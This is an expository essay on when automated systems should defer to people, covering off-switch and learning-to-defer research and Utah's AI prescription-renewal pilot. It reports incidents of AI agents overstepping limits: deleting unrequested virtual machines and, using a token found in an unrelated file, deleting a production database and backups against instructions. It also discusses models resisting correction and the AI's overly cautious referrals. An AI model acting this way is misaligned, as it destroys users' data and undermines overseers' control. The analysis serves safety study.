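Defenders of trials answer that this overstates what the doctor knows. *Providing treatment as part of a fair test*, a chapter of Testing Treatments, a book for the public, quotes a medical ethicist who argues that when the merits of treatments are uncertain, "The trial is the treatment." On this view, a random choice is then as good as any other, and recording the results is a further benefit. The chapter's main example is childhood leukaemia, which killed almost every child soon after diagnosis until the 1960s. About 85 in 100 now survive, after decades in which most children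 with the disease took part in randomised trials. That is strong evidence that trials helped later children, but not that joining a trial was best for each child in it.

The ethicist's argument works when the options look equally good. It doesn't cover the patient at p = 0.3, whose expected gain is 5 points from treatment but only 2.5 from a coin toss. Thompson sampling reduces this loss but doesn't remove it. In the run above, the fifth patient got B although A looked better, and would have had reason to complain if B had failed.

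The same chapter describes a British paediatrician's complaint that he needed permission to give a treatment to half of his patients in a fair comparison, but not to give it to all of them. Charles Bosk, an American sociologist, summed up the attitude as "anything goes, as long as we promise not to learn from the experience". The complaint is reasonable, because a rule that makes it harder to test a treatment than to use it untested doesn't protect anyone from treatments like the steroids in the CRASH trial.

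Still, trials should be reviewed, because researchers want results as well as healthy patients, and a manufacturer testing its own system also wants sales. It makes more sense to tighten the rules for untested treatment than to loosen them for trials. A manufacturer that changes the threshold on every device it has sold is experimenting on all of its patients without a comparison group. It should need at least as much permission for that as for changing half the devices and measuring the difference.

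Patients with an implant can consent in advance to the device making random choices, once they know when it will do so and how much they might lose. A person who arrives unconscious at a hospital can't consent, which is a reason to limit random choices in emergencies to options that look nearly equal.

### Software agents and commands that nobody can undo

A software agent can often make its actions reversible with little effort. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a database is only a test copy, and rebuilding a real one would take 1,000 hours. The expected loss from deleting it is 10 hours. The agent could instead spend perhaps a minute renaming the database, then delete it a week later if nobody has missed it.

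AI companies ask for this sort of caution, but not for constant checking. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic does not want them to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, for instance while working as agents, even if someone asks for them. It also does not want an agent to check in more than a simple task requires. OpenAI, in explaining the rules for its own models, expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. These aims are compatible if an agent works freely on steps it can undo and asks questions only about the rest.

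Models do not always behave this way. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety, OpenAI found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user hadn't asked for, though the rates were low. In one case from a simulation of internal use, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted files on them, possibly destroying unsaved work. OpenAI found in tests that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

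In late April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login credential did not match. It looked for a way round the problem and found an access token in an unrelated file. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that it deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, with one request to the cloud provider, Railway.

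*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the model's reply was that it had guessed instead of checking. That fits the events, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (ChatAI, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data, though it took 30 hours to get the business running again.

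A written instruction had also failed in July 2025, when an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on all changes, as Fortune (2025) reported. Instructions depend on the agent's judgment just when that judgment is going wrong. Software can also have limits that don't depend on the agent's judgment, like the maximum dose on an insulin pump. The operator can issue tokens that do not permit deletion, keep backups where the same command cannot reach them, and require a person to confirm the few commands that remain dangerous. A cloud provider can hold deleted data for several days before erasing it, so that someone has time to notice a mistake that took nine seconds to make.

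## Handing the decision to a person or stopping safely

Asking a person to confirm a dangerous command helps only if that person is likely to decide better than the system, and soon enough to matter. A system should therefore defer when:

Person's expected result − cost of asking > system's own expected result

In the earlier example of the patient at p = 0.3, q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If the system gives the drug without asking, it gains 5 points on average. If it asks a reviewer who identifies the correct value of q 80% of the time and treats only when they think it is 0.9, the average rises to 6.1 points, as it did with an equally accurate test.

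If the penalty for asking is 0.5 points, deferring gains 5.6 points and the system should defer. If a long queue raises the penalty to 3 points, deferring gains only 3.1 and the system should give the drug itself. Asking would then be worthwhile only if the reviewer were right at least about 96% of the time.

The same reviewer is more useful for some patients than for others:

| Patient's p | Best gain without asking | Gain with the reviewer | Benefit of asking, before its cost |
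|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 (withhold) | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0 (either choice) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 5 (treat) | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 15 (treat) | 13.5 | −1.5 |

For the patient at p = 0.5, asking the reviewer does harm even with no penalty for asking. Wrongly withholding the drug from this patient loses 35 points, while giving a drug that mostly doesn't work loses only 5. A reviewer who took p into account would treat this patient whatever they thought of the drug, so the system should show reviewers its estimate of p. If the reviewer has time for only one patient, they should review the one at p = 0.2.

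### Learning when to defer

Some systems, like the kitchen robot that used conformal prediction, ask a person for help whenever their confidence is low. They may hand over cases that the person finds just as hard. Learning to defer means training a program on past cases to recognise where the person does better. One early method adds "defer" to the program's list of possible answers, and another trains a separate program to decide when to hand over. Both methods require the right answer for each past case.

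Nobody knows the right answer for a past treatment, because the records show only one of the two possible outcomes. Clinicians may also have acted on something that the records omit, such as how frail a patient looked. Ghoummaid and Shalit (2024), in *When to Act and When to Ask*, treat this second problem as a reason to defer. A hidden factor can distort the records in this way only if it influenced the clinicians' choices, so the clinicians had access to it even though the program does not. Their method has four steps:

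1. Set a limit on how much hidden factors could have changed the odds that a clinician would treat.
2. Use the records and this limit to estimate the best and worst plausible average results for each kind of patient, with and without treatment.
3. For each past patient, calculate a penalty for treating, withholding and deferring. The penalty for treating or withholding is the best plausible result of the other option minus the worst plausible result of the one chosen. The penalty for deferring is the worst plausible result of the option the clinician rejected minus the result the patient actually had.
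4. Train the program to choose the option with the lowest penalty from a patient's recorded characteristics.

Here are two illustrative patients, both treated by a clinician, with health scored from 0 to 100:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible results with treatment | 40 to 80 | 40 to 50 |
| Plausible results without it | 50 to 70 | 60 to 80 |
| Actual result | 75 | 45 |
| Penalty for treating | 70 − 40 = 30 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
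| Penalty for withholding | 80 − 50 = 30 | 50 − 60 = −10 |
| Penalty for deferring | 50 − 75 = −25 | 60 − 45 = 15 |
| Choice | Defer | Withhold |

*Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler rule, which is to defer whenever the plausible range for the treatment effect includes zero. In the worked example, the gain ranges from −7 to 17, so a system that applied this rule to the gain would defer no matter how long the queue was or how poor the reviewer. Ghoummaid and Shalit prove that if the ranges contain a patient's true outcomes, the lowest-penalty choice does at least as well for that patient as either the simpler rule or the clinician.

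In a simulation, the method beat the human policy at every limit tested on hidden factors, while two rival methods did so only when the limit was near the true value. A second test used real infants' records with simulated outcomes and an invented expert who always chose correctly when the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was about 59% of cases. The method did best when it deferred about 60% of decisions, which suggests that it had learned where the expert was strong. Real clinicians are less predictable than this invented expert. The method also assumes that clinicians will decide deferred cases as they did before, but a clinician who starts to receive only difficult cases may behave differently.

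Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* that the penalty for deferring depends on each patient's outcome, which is partly luck. If patient A had scored 45 by chance, the penalty would have been 5 instead of −25. Their version defers more often when the two ranges overlap more, and it outperformed existing methods in their simulations. But overlap measures the system's uncertainty without accounting for what the clinician knows, so this version may also hand over cases that nobody can judge well.

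When treatment lasts for days, the system also has to decide when to hand over to a person. The program in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares handing over now with handing over one step later. It hands over now if this is likely enough to improve the long-term result by more than the penalty for asking. In a small artificial problem, the machine's choices in three harmless-looking states made a harmful state more likely later. The program handed over in those three states, while a version that considered only the immediate result waited until the harm had occurred.

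| Average result (higher is better) | Machine alone | Expert policy alone | Combined | Steps deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% |
| HIV records, first case | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% |
| HIV records, second case | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% |

The combination scored highest each time, though in the first HIV case its margin of error overlapped with the expert policy's. In the diabetes simulator, another program played the clinician. Looking ahead also added little there, since the version that considered only immediate results scored 36.8.

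### Using a person's choice as evidence

A system can also ask a human reviewer for a recommendation but make the decision itself. If the reviewer is right 60% of the time, deferring gains 3.7 points, while a system that only consults the reviewer can ignore the recommendation, act alone and gain 5. If the reviewer is right only 20% of the time, deferring loses 1.1 points, but a system that knows this can do the opposite of what the reviewer recommends and gain 6.1.

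Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Characterizing the Limits of Autonomous Systems*, simulated a physician who chose treatments based partly on patients' psychological state and social circumstances, which a machine could not observe. The physician did worse than chance. A machine that ignored the physician did no better than chance, but one that used the physician's intended choice consistently did better, because that choice carried information about the hidden factors.

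They also prove that the best policy using the person's intended choice is never worse than the best policy without it. If the person's choices depend only on things the machine also observes, a fully autonomous policy can do equally well. These results ignore the burden of asking. They also require the person to keep choosing in the same way, but a physician who discovers that the machine does the opposite of what they recommend will probably stop giving honest answers.

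### The off-switch game

A person may also want to stop a system that has not asked for help. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a system has any reason to allow this. In the game, a machine can switch itself off, act at once and disable its off switch, or propose the action and wait for a person to either let it proceed or switch it off. The machine is designed to do what is best for the person, but only the person knows the action's true value, U.

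In the original game, the person has private knowledge of their own preferences. The arithmetic is the same if the person knows q instead. A perfectly informed person allows the drug when U is 17 and stops it when U is −7, so waiting gains 8.5 points on average, compared with 5 for acting at once.

The machine does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational, informed person to decide is never worse than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The advantage here is 3.5 points, the same as the value of learning q. If the machine were certain of U, the advantage would be zero.

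A machine that is less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful, even though making it as unsure as possible might seem safest. In the researchers' model, results were best when the machine's uncertainty matched the evidence, and the loss from excess doubt was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake:

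Probability of allowing the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

A larger β means more mistakes. For the drug system:

| β | Blocks the drug when it works | Allows it when it mostly doesn't | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 8.5 |
| 5 | 3% | 20% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 15% | 33% | 6.0 |
| 20 | 30% | 41% | 4.5 |

When β is 20, a system that maximises expected gain will bypass the person, since acting alone gains 5. This is sometimes right, as in the researchers' example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the unaccompanied toddler it is taking to preschool. But a system that wrongly believes its competent operator is careless would bypass them for the same reason.

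Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* that when the machine's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it waits if and only if the size of μ is at most σ² / (2β). With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 12, as in the worked example, it waits as long as β is no more than 14.4. Doubling the standard deviation would quadruple the limit on β. Agrawal and colleagues also show that machines that would each wait alone may not wait as a group if the value of their combined actions is not the sum of the separate values.

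A robot's ability to judge when to overrule a person depends on its model of what that person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that blindly obeys an imperfect person. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot obeys less than it should. If the model includes irrelevant considerations, the robot obeys more and still does better than one that blindly obeys. A designer who is unsure whether a consideration matters should therefore probably include it.

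The reassuring result also assumes that the machine loses nothing by asking and asks only once. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to these assumptions, or to the assumption that the person is rational, can lead a machine to resist correction. In the worked example, even a perfect reviewer is not worth waiting for if the wait loses more than 3.5 points. In a reply to the game, summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper*, Carey argues for a form of shutdown that depends on weaker assumptions. It would need one small, verified part of the system to work, rather than the machine's whole model of what people want. For the drug system, that part could be a switch that cuts power to the pump whatever the software calculates. This is a better basis for safety than the game alone, provided that stopping the pump is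 not itself dangerous.

### When the machine knows something the person does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

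| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks without describing the code, the person's best reply is to allow it only on version 2.0, which gains 1 point on average. The pair gains an average of 1.75 points if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. So an assistant sometimes has reason not to ask, even when it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational. If it could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and gain 2 points on average. Partial fixes are less reliable, since Garber and colleagues prove that giving the person more information, or the assistant less, can make the assistant defer less often.

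Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. Lifting the load would be worth 430 points if the shelf were sound, but it would lose 840 points with the bracket broken. The supervisor cannot see the bracket and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%:

Supervisor's estimate: 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

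If the robot asks, a supervisor who relies on this estimate lets it proceed, because the supervisor would intervene only if the chance of a hazard seemed higher than about 34%. Asking carries a 100-point penalty and would change nothing, so the robot goes ahead without asking, and the load falls. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the supervisor would treat a request as a warning and stop the lift. Tong shows that the supervisor can also learn to respond this way through repeated experience.

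The robot in this model can only proceed or ask. A real one should also be able to refuse a lift it knows is dangerous. The example still gives a good reason to include the grounds for a request, such as "the bracket has collapsed", because a bare request for approval leaves the reviewer with only their prior estimate.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

A reviewer who has seen hundreds of sound proposals may start to approve them without looking. If the reviewer in the worked example examines half of the cases and approves the rest, the average gain falls from 6.1 points to 5.55. Subtracting 0.5 points for the review leaves 5.05, which is hardly better than having no reviewer. If the reviewer approves everything, the gain after the same subtraction is 4.5, and the hospital may wrongly believe that it has a safeguard.

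People can also rely too much on a machine while examining each case. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%. These results come from an experiment, not routine care, but they suggest that experience reduces over-reliance without removing it.

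A reviewer's approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully they review proposals. If 99 out of 100 proposals are sound, a reviewer who approves every one is right 99% of the time but catches no errors. A better test is to mix in a few proposals with known faults and count how many the reviewer catches. Physician review of AI prescriptions in Utah could use the same test.

The system could also ask for the reviewer's own judgment before showing its proposal. In the worked example, the reviewer would first judge whether the drug is likely to work, then see p and the recommendation. This takes longer, but it preserves the independent information that Zhang and Bareinboim's method needs and that would be lost if the reviewer merely repeated the recommendation.

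### Fallback states

If nobody answers, or the system can no longer work safely, it has to move to a fallback state. This is another action with uncertain effects, though designers may think of it as leaving the decision. Suppose the reviewer answers in time for 60% of requests. If the system withholds the drug when there is no answer, asking gains 0.6 × 6.1 = 3.7 points, which is worse than never asking. If it gives the drug in those cases, asking gains 3.7 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.7 points.

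A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed how a fallback can cause harm. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated it for Cruise, which ran the driverless car, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes. According to their reports, published in January 2024, a human driver in another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which also hit her and then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull out of traffic, as programmed, and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash.

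Pulling over is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause another collision. Suppose pulling over prevents 1 point of harm on average but causes 1,000 points if someone is under the car. It is worthwhile only if the chance that someone is there is below 1 in 1,000. After an ordinary sensor fault, the chance is probably far lower. After a collision with a pedestrian whom the car can no longer locate, it is far higher, and the car should stay still. The system therefore needs more than one fallback state, and evidence about its surroundings before it chooses between them.

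### When every car asks at once

A fallback that works for one vehicle can fail when a whole fleet uses it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some replies came late, which added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

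Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose 20 people can each answer two requests a minute, and requests normally arrive at ten a minute, so hardly any have to wait. If a power cut raises the rate to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request has to wait five minutes. The company could have enough staff for every ordinary day and still have too few during a power cut, because it makes all the cars request help at once.

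Waymo paused its service and had the cars pull over and park so that it could return them to depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and said afterwards that it would give cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but the cars' own decisions at dark signals will matter more. When replies are slow, cars could also send requests for only the most doubtful crossings. Before an emergency, the operator should test what happens when many cars send requests at once and when nobody replies.

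### Letting the patient cancel

Some medical devices ask the patient, so the decision doesn't have to wait in a queue. The wearable defibrillator lets the patient cancel a shock by pressing two buttons at the same time. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar phone or watch app for implanted devices. An alert and stable patient would press a button to stop the treatment, and the device would deliver it if the patient had lost consciousness and couldn't press the button.

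The design works because a patient's failure to cancel is evidence that they have the condition. In the worked example, suppose 90% of patients with the condition are too ill to cancel, and 10% of those without it also fail to cancel, perhaps because their phone is in another room. If a patient at p = 0.3 does not cancel, the probability of the condition rises to 0.79. If the patient cancels, it falls to about 0.05. With q at 0.5, treating only those who don't cancel gains 10.1 points on average, and treating everyone gains 5, before subtracting any harm from the delay.

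A patient who cancels treatment may still get worse, so Noordman and colleagues suggest repeating the alert every ten seconds for the first minute, every minute for the next nine, and every five minutes for the following hour. The device could check blood pressure between alerts and override the patient if the heart rate passed a set limit. The app is still only a proposal. Noordman and colleagues warn that an alarm could distract a driver, a bystander could press the button, and criminals could hack the software. They recommend a randomised trial to test whether the app safely reduces unnecessary treatment.

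The same default would be harder to justify if the device asked a remote reviewer. A patient who doesn't respond may have collapsed, but a reviewer who doesn't respond may just have 200 other requests waiting.

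## Granting autonomy in stages: prescription renewal in Utah

In January 2026 Utah announced a 12-month pilot in which AI made by Doctronic, a health technology company, renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians review every renewal at first, and the state plans to reduce that review as evidence grows. The service went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. State and federal law do not normally let software handle prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the requirements and that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

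A renewal is in some ways an easier decision than the one in the worked example. A clinician has already chosen the drug, the patient is already taking it, and nobody has to decide within seconds. The main uncertainty is whether the drug still suits the patient, whose kidney function may have declined since the last prescription. But if the system refuses a renewal, the patient may run out of a medicine they need.

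### How a renewal works

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties had signed the previous October, sets out what happens before each renewal:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle.
2. The system checks Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.
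3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they don't, or if the case is complex, it passes the case to a physician.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the physician works for Doctronic's own telehealth service. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a physician. The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

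The agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | A physician checks every renewal before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Physicians check every renewal afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | Physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the AI but sets no minimum. Utah later set minimums for Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

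### What the system should see first

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not what has happened to the patient since. In May the office considered whether the system should also have to see the patient's full health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a record can add:

- a kidney test showing that a dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, is no longer safe;
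- a blood pressure reading so low that the patient may need less of a drug;
- a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking an antidepressant;
- a recent pregnancy;
- a discharge note saying that a hospital stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active.

Many people who renew prescriptions don't see these things either. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. Telehealth clinicians renew drugs for patients they have never met, usually without earlier records. In ordinary primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of requests with little review of each patient, though the office acknowledges that precise national data on this are limited.

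The comparison shows that a strict rule would hold the AI to a higher standard than some existing services, but it doesn't show that those services are safe. The office also points out that a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them, while Doctronic's system has only a text conversation. Past records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers. An emergency refill is a stopgap, whereas Doctronic's renewals can last 90 days and the patient can return for another.

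The office set out three options:

| Option | What must happen by the patient's second visit | If the patient declines |
|---|---|---|
| A | The system retrieves the record, or the patient agrees to a free telehealth appointment | No renewal by the AI |
| B | The system recommends one or the other | It records the reason and can still renew |
| C | Nothing new | – |

The office recommended option B, partly because the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which a record matters most and physicians check every renewal in phase 1. It also reasoned that the AI would have about as much information as pharmacists and telehealth clinicians do. It expected the pilot to produce useful data, including patients' reasons for declining. It was concerned that option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate.

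The argument from the drug list is weak. The office says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, and in the same memorandum the office lists kidney and thyroid tests among the benefits of a record. Physicians also stop reviewing each renewal in advance at the end of phase 1, when the record would become more important. The argument about access is better, although option A would exclude only people who lacked a retrievable record and refused a free appointment.

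Whether A or B is better depends on how many patients supply a record when they don't have to. In the worked example, treating the patient with p at 0.3 and q at 0.5 gains 5 points. Suppose one such patient in 20 has kidney damage that only the record would reveal, and the drug does that patient a further 60 points of harm. Treating without the record then gains 5 − 3 = 2 points on average. With the record, the system treats the other 19 in 20 and gains 4.75 points. If 78% of patients have a record that the system can retrieve, and the others get no treatment under option A:

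| Option | Average gain per patient |
|---|---|
| A | 0.78 × 4.75 = 3.7 |
| B, if everyone with a record supplies it | 0.78 × 4.75 + 0.22 × 2 = 4.1 |
| B, if half of them supply it | 0.39 × 4.75 + 0.61 × 2 = 3.1 |
| C | 2.0 |

On these figures, option B is better only if at least about 80% of the patients who have a record supply it. If the patients without a record accepted the telehealth appointment, and the physician found the kidney damage, option A would gain up to 4.75 points and beat B in every case. Under option B, Doctronic will learn how many patients decline. The office would also need to know how often a record changes the decision. It could find out by having physicians judge a sample of requests without the record and then with it.

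### Conditions for single drugs

For some drugs the office proposed stricter rules, after members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had objected to them:

| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, and other drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots | Before each refill, ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new drugs such as aspirin, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" goes to a physician. Require current laboratory values, a first fill of 30 days, a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that |
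| Prednisone and methylprednisolone, which are steroids | Never renew a short, tapering course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a basic metabolic panel, a blood test that covers salts and kidney function, within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |

Flecainide is one of the drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths in the CAST trial. A patient taking it could truthfully tell the system that their palpitations had stopped and they felt well, so the system's questions about whether the drug was working would not reveal the danger. Before the launch, several Utah clinicians checked the drug list and had other drugs removed, but flecainide stayed on it until the board members objected.

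There is good reason to require a blood test as well as the bleeding questions, because the test doesn't depend on the patient noticing a symptom and reporting it. For these few drugs, the conditions are close to option A, because the system can't renew a prescription without a recent result. A rule for each drug makes more sense than one rule for all of them, since a kidney test could change the decision about a clot-preventing drug but is unlikely to change the decision about an allergy spray.

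The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that flecainide and butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills, are no longer on the list. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the office prepared for the medical board, also mentions improved requirements for health records and a clearer process for certain drugs, but gives no details.

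### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board, which advises the state, learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and look for side effects and interactions. It warned that without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

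The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a physician still approved every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to review the data with them, and the two sides later formed a joint working group.

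This was a reasonable answer about the risk in April, when a physician had to approve every renewal before it could reach a pharmacy. It didn't address the board's larger concern about what would happen once physicians stopped checking first. The board described how a physician ought to handle a refill, but the office's account of queues in primary care suggests that many refills get less attention than that. The useful comparison is between how the AI handles refills and how physicians actually handle them, and neither side had data on it.

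Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises further objections that Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised in a March commentary. Doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in, and may then find other health problems, so easier renewals could mean fewer chances to find them. The limit on consecutive renewals partly addresses this concern. Mello also thought the evidence from before the launch was too limited. Doctronic's proposal to the state relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2%. The study did not cover renewals or follow what happened to the patients.

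The state has acted on two of the other complaints. Mello noted in March that nobody planned an independent evaluation, and the state has since started one. Mello also noted that Doctronic disclaimed liability in its terms of service, which included the words "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. Its current rules bar companies in the programme from broad disclaimers of this kind and require them to carry malpractice cover for AI or insure themselves.

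### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The sample was small, and the published accounts of the results don't include the number of cases. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The right-hand column below shows what the percentages would mean if there had been 250 requests:

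| Result | Share | Out of 250 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 180 |
| The first physician agreed | 91% of those | 164 |
| The first or second physician agreed | 97% of those | 175 |
| The AI passed the case to a physician | 28% of requests | 70 |
| The physician agreed that it should | 69% of those | 48 |
| The physician found this overly cautious | 31% of those | 22 |

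TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that when the first physician did not agree to a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. A full health record might have supplied those results.

The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Out of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician approved 91 and the second approved six of the other nine. If the two physicians were interchangeable, the second would also have objected to about six of the 91 that the first approved, leaving about 85 that both approved.

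The state's slides for the board say that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, and the same arithmetic gives this claim some support. On these assumptions, two physicians would reach the same answer in about 88 cases out of 100, compared with 91 for a physician and the AI. So some of the disagreement with the AI probably reflects differences between physicians rather than mistakes by the AI.

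How the state counts agreement could determine whether a system advances. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the 98% pass mark Utah set for Legion. An agreement rate is also hard to interpret without the share of cases the AI did not handle itself, since a system could reach almost 100% by renewing only the simplest prescriptions.

The unnecessary referrals are about 9% of all requests. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) quotes the office as calling such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and saying that the office is in no hurry to see less of it. Adam Oskowitz, a founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the additional renewals will be ones that are too doubtful for the present system to approve. The agreement rate so far comes from easier cases and would not apply to these renewals, so physicians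 should check all of them before they go out.

### Why agreement does not show that patients are well

Agreement with physicians is a surrogate outcome. It would be a good one if physicians were nearly always right and had all the relevant facts, but in the pilot they judged each renewal from the information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a patient's recent fall, the physician might not have known about it either, and the two would have agreed.

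The system and its reviewers can also share a mistaken belief about the drug. If they all put q at 0.5 when it is really 0.3, they will agree to treat the patient at p = 0.3, and their agreement will hide the error.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine physicians, made a similar objection in a June letter to the board, arguing that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe to use independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, contributes to medication errors or works less well for underserved groups. It also warned that reviewers may trust the AI too much, as even experienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment.

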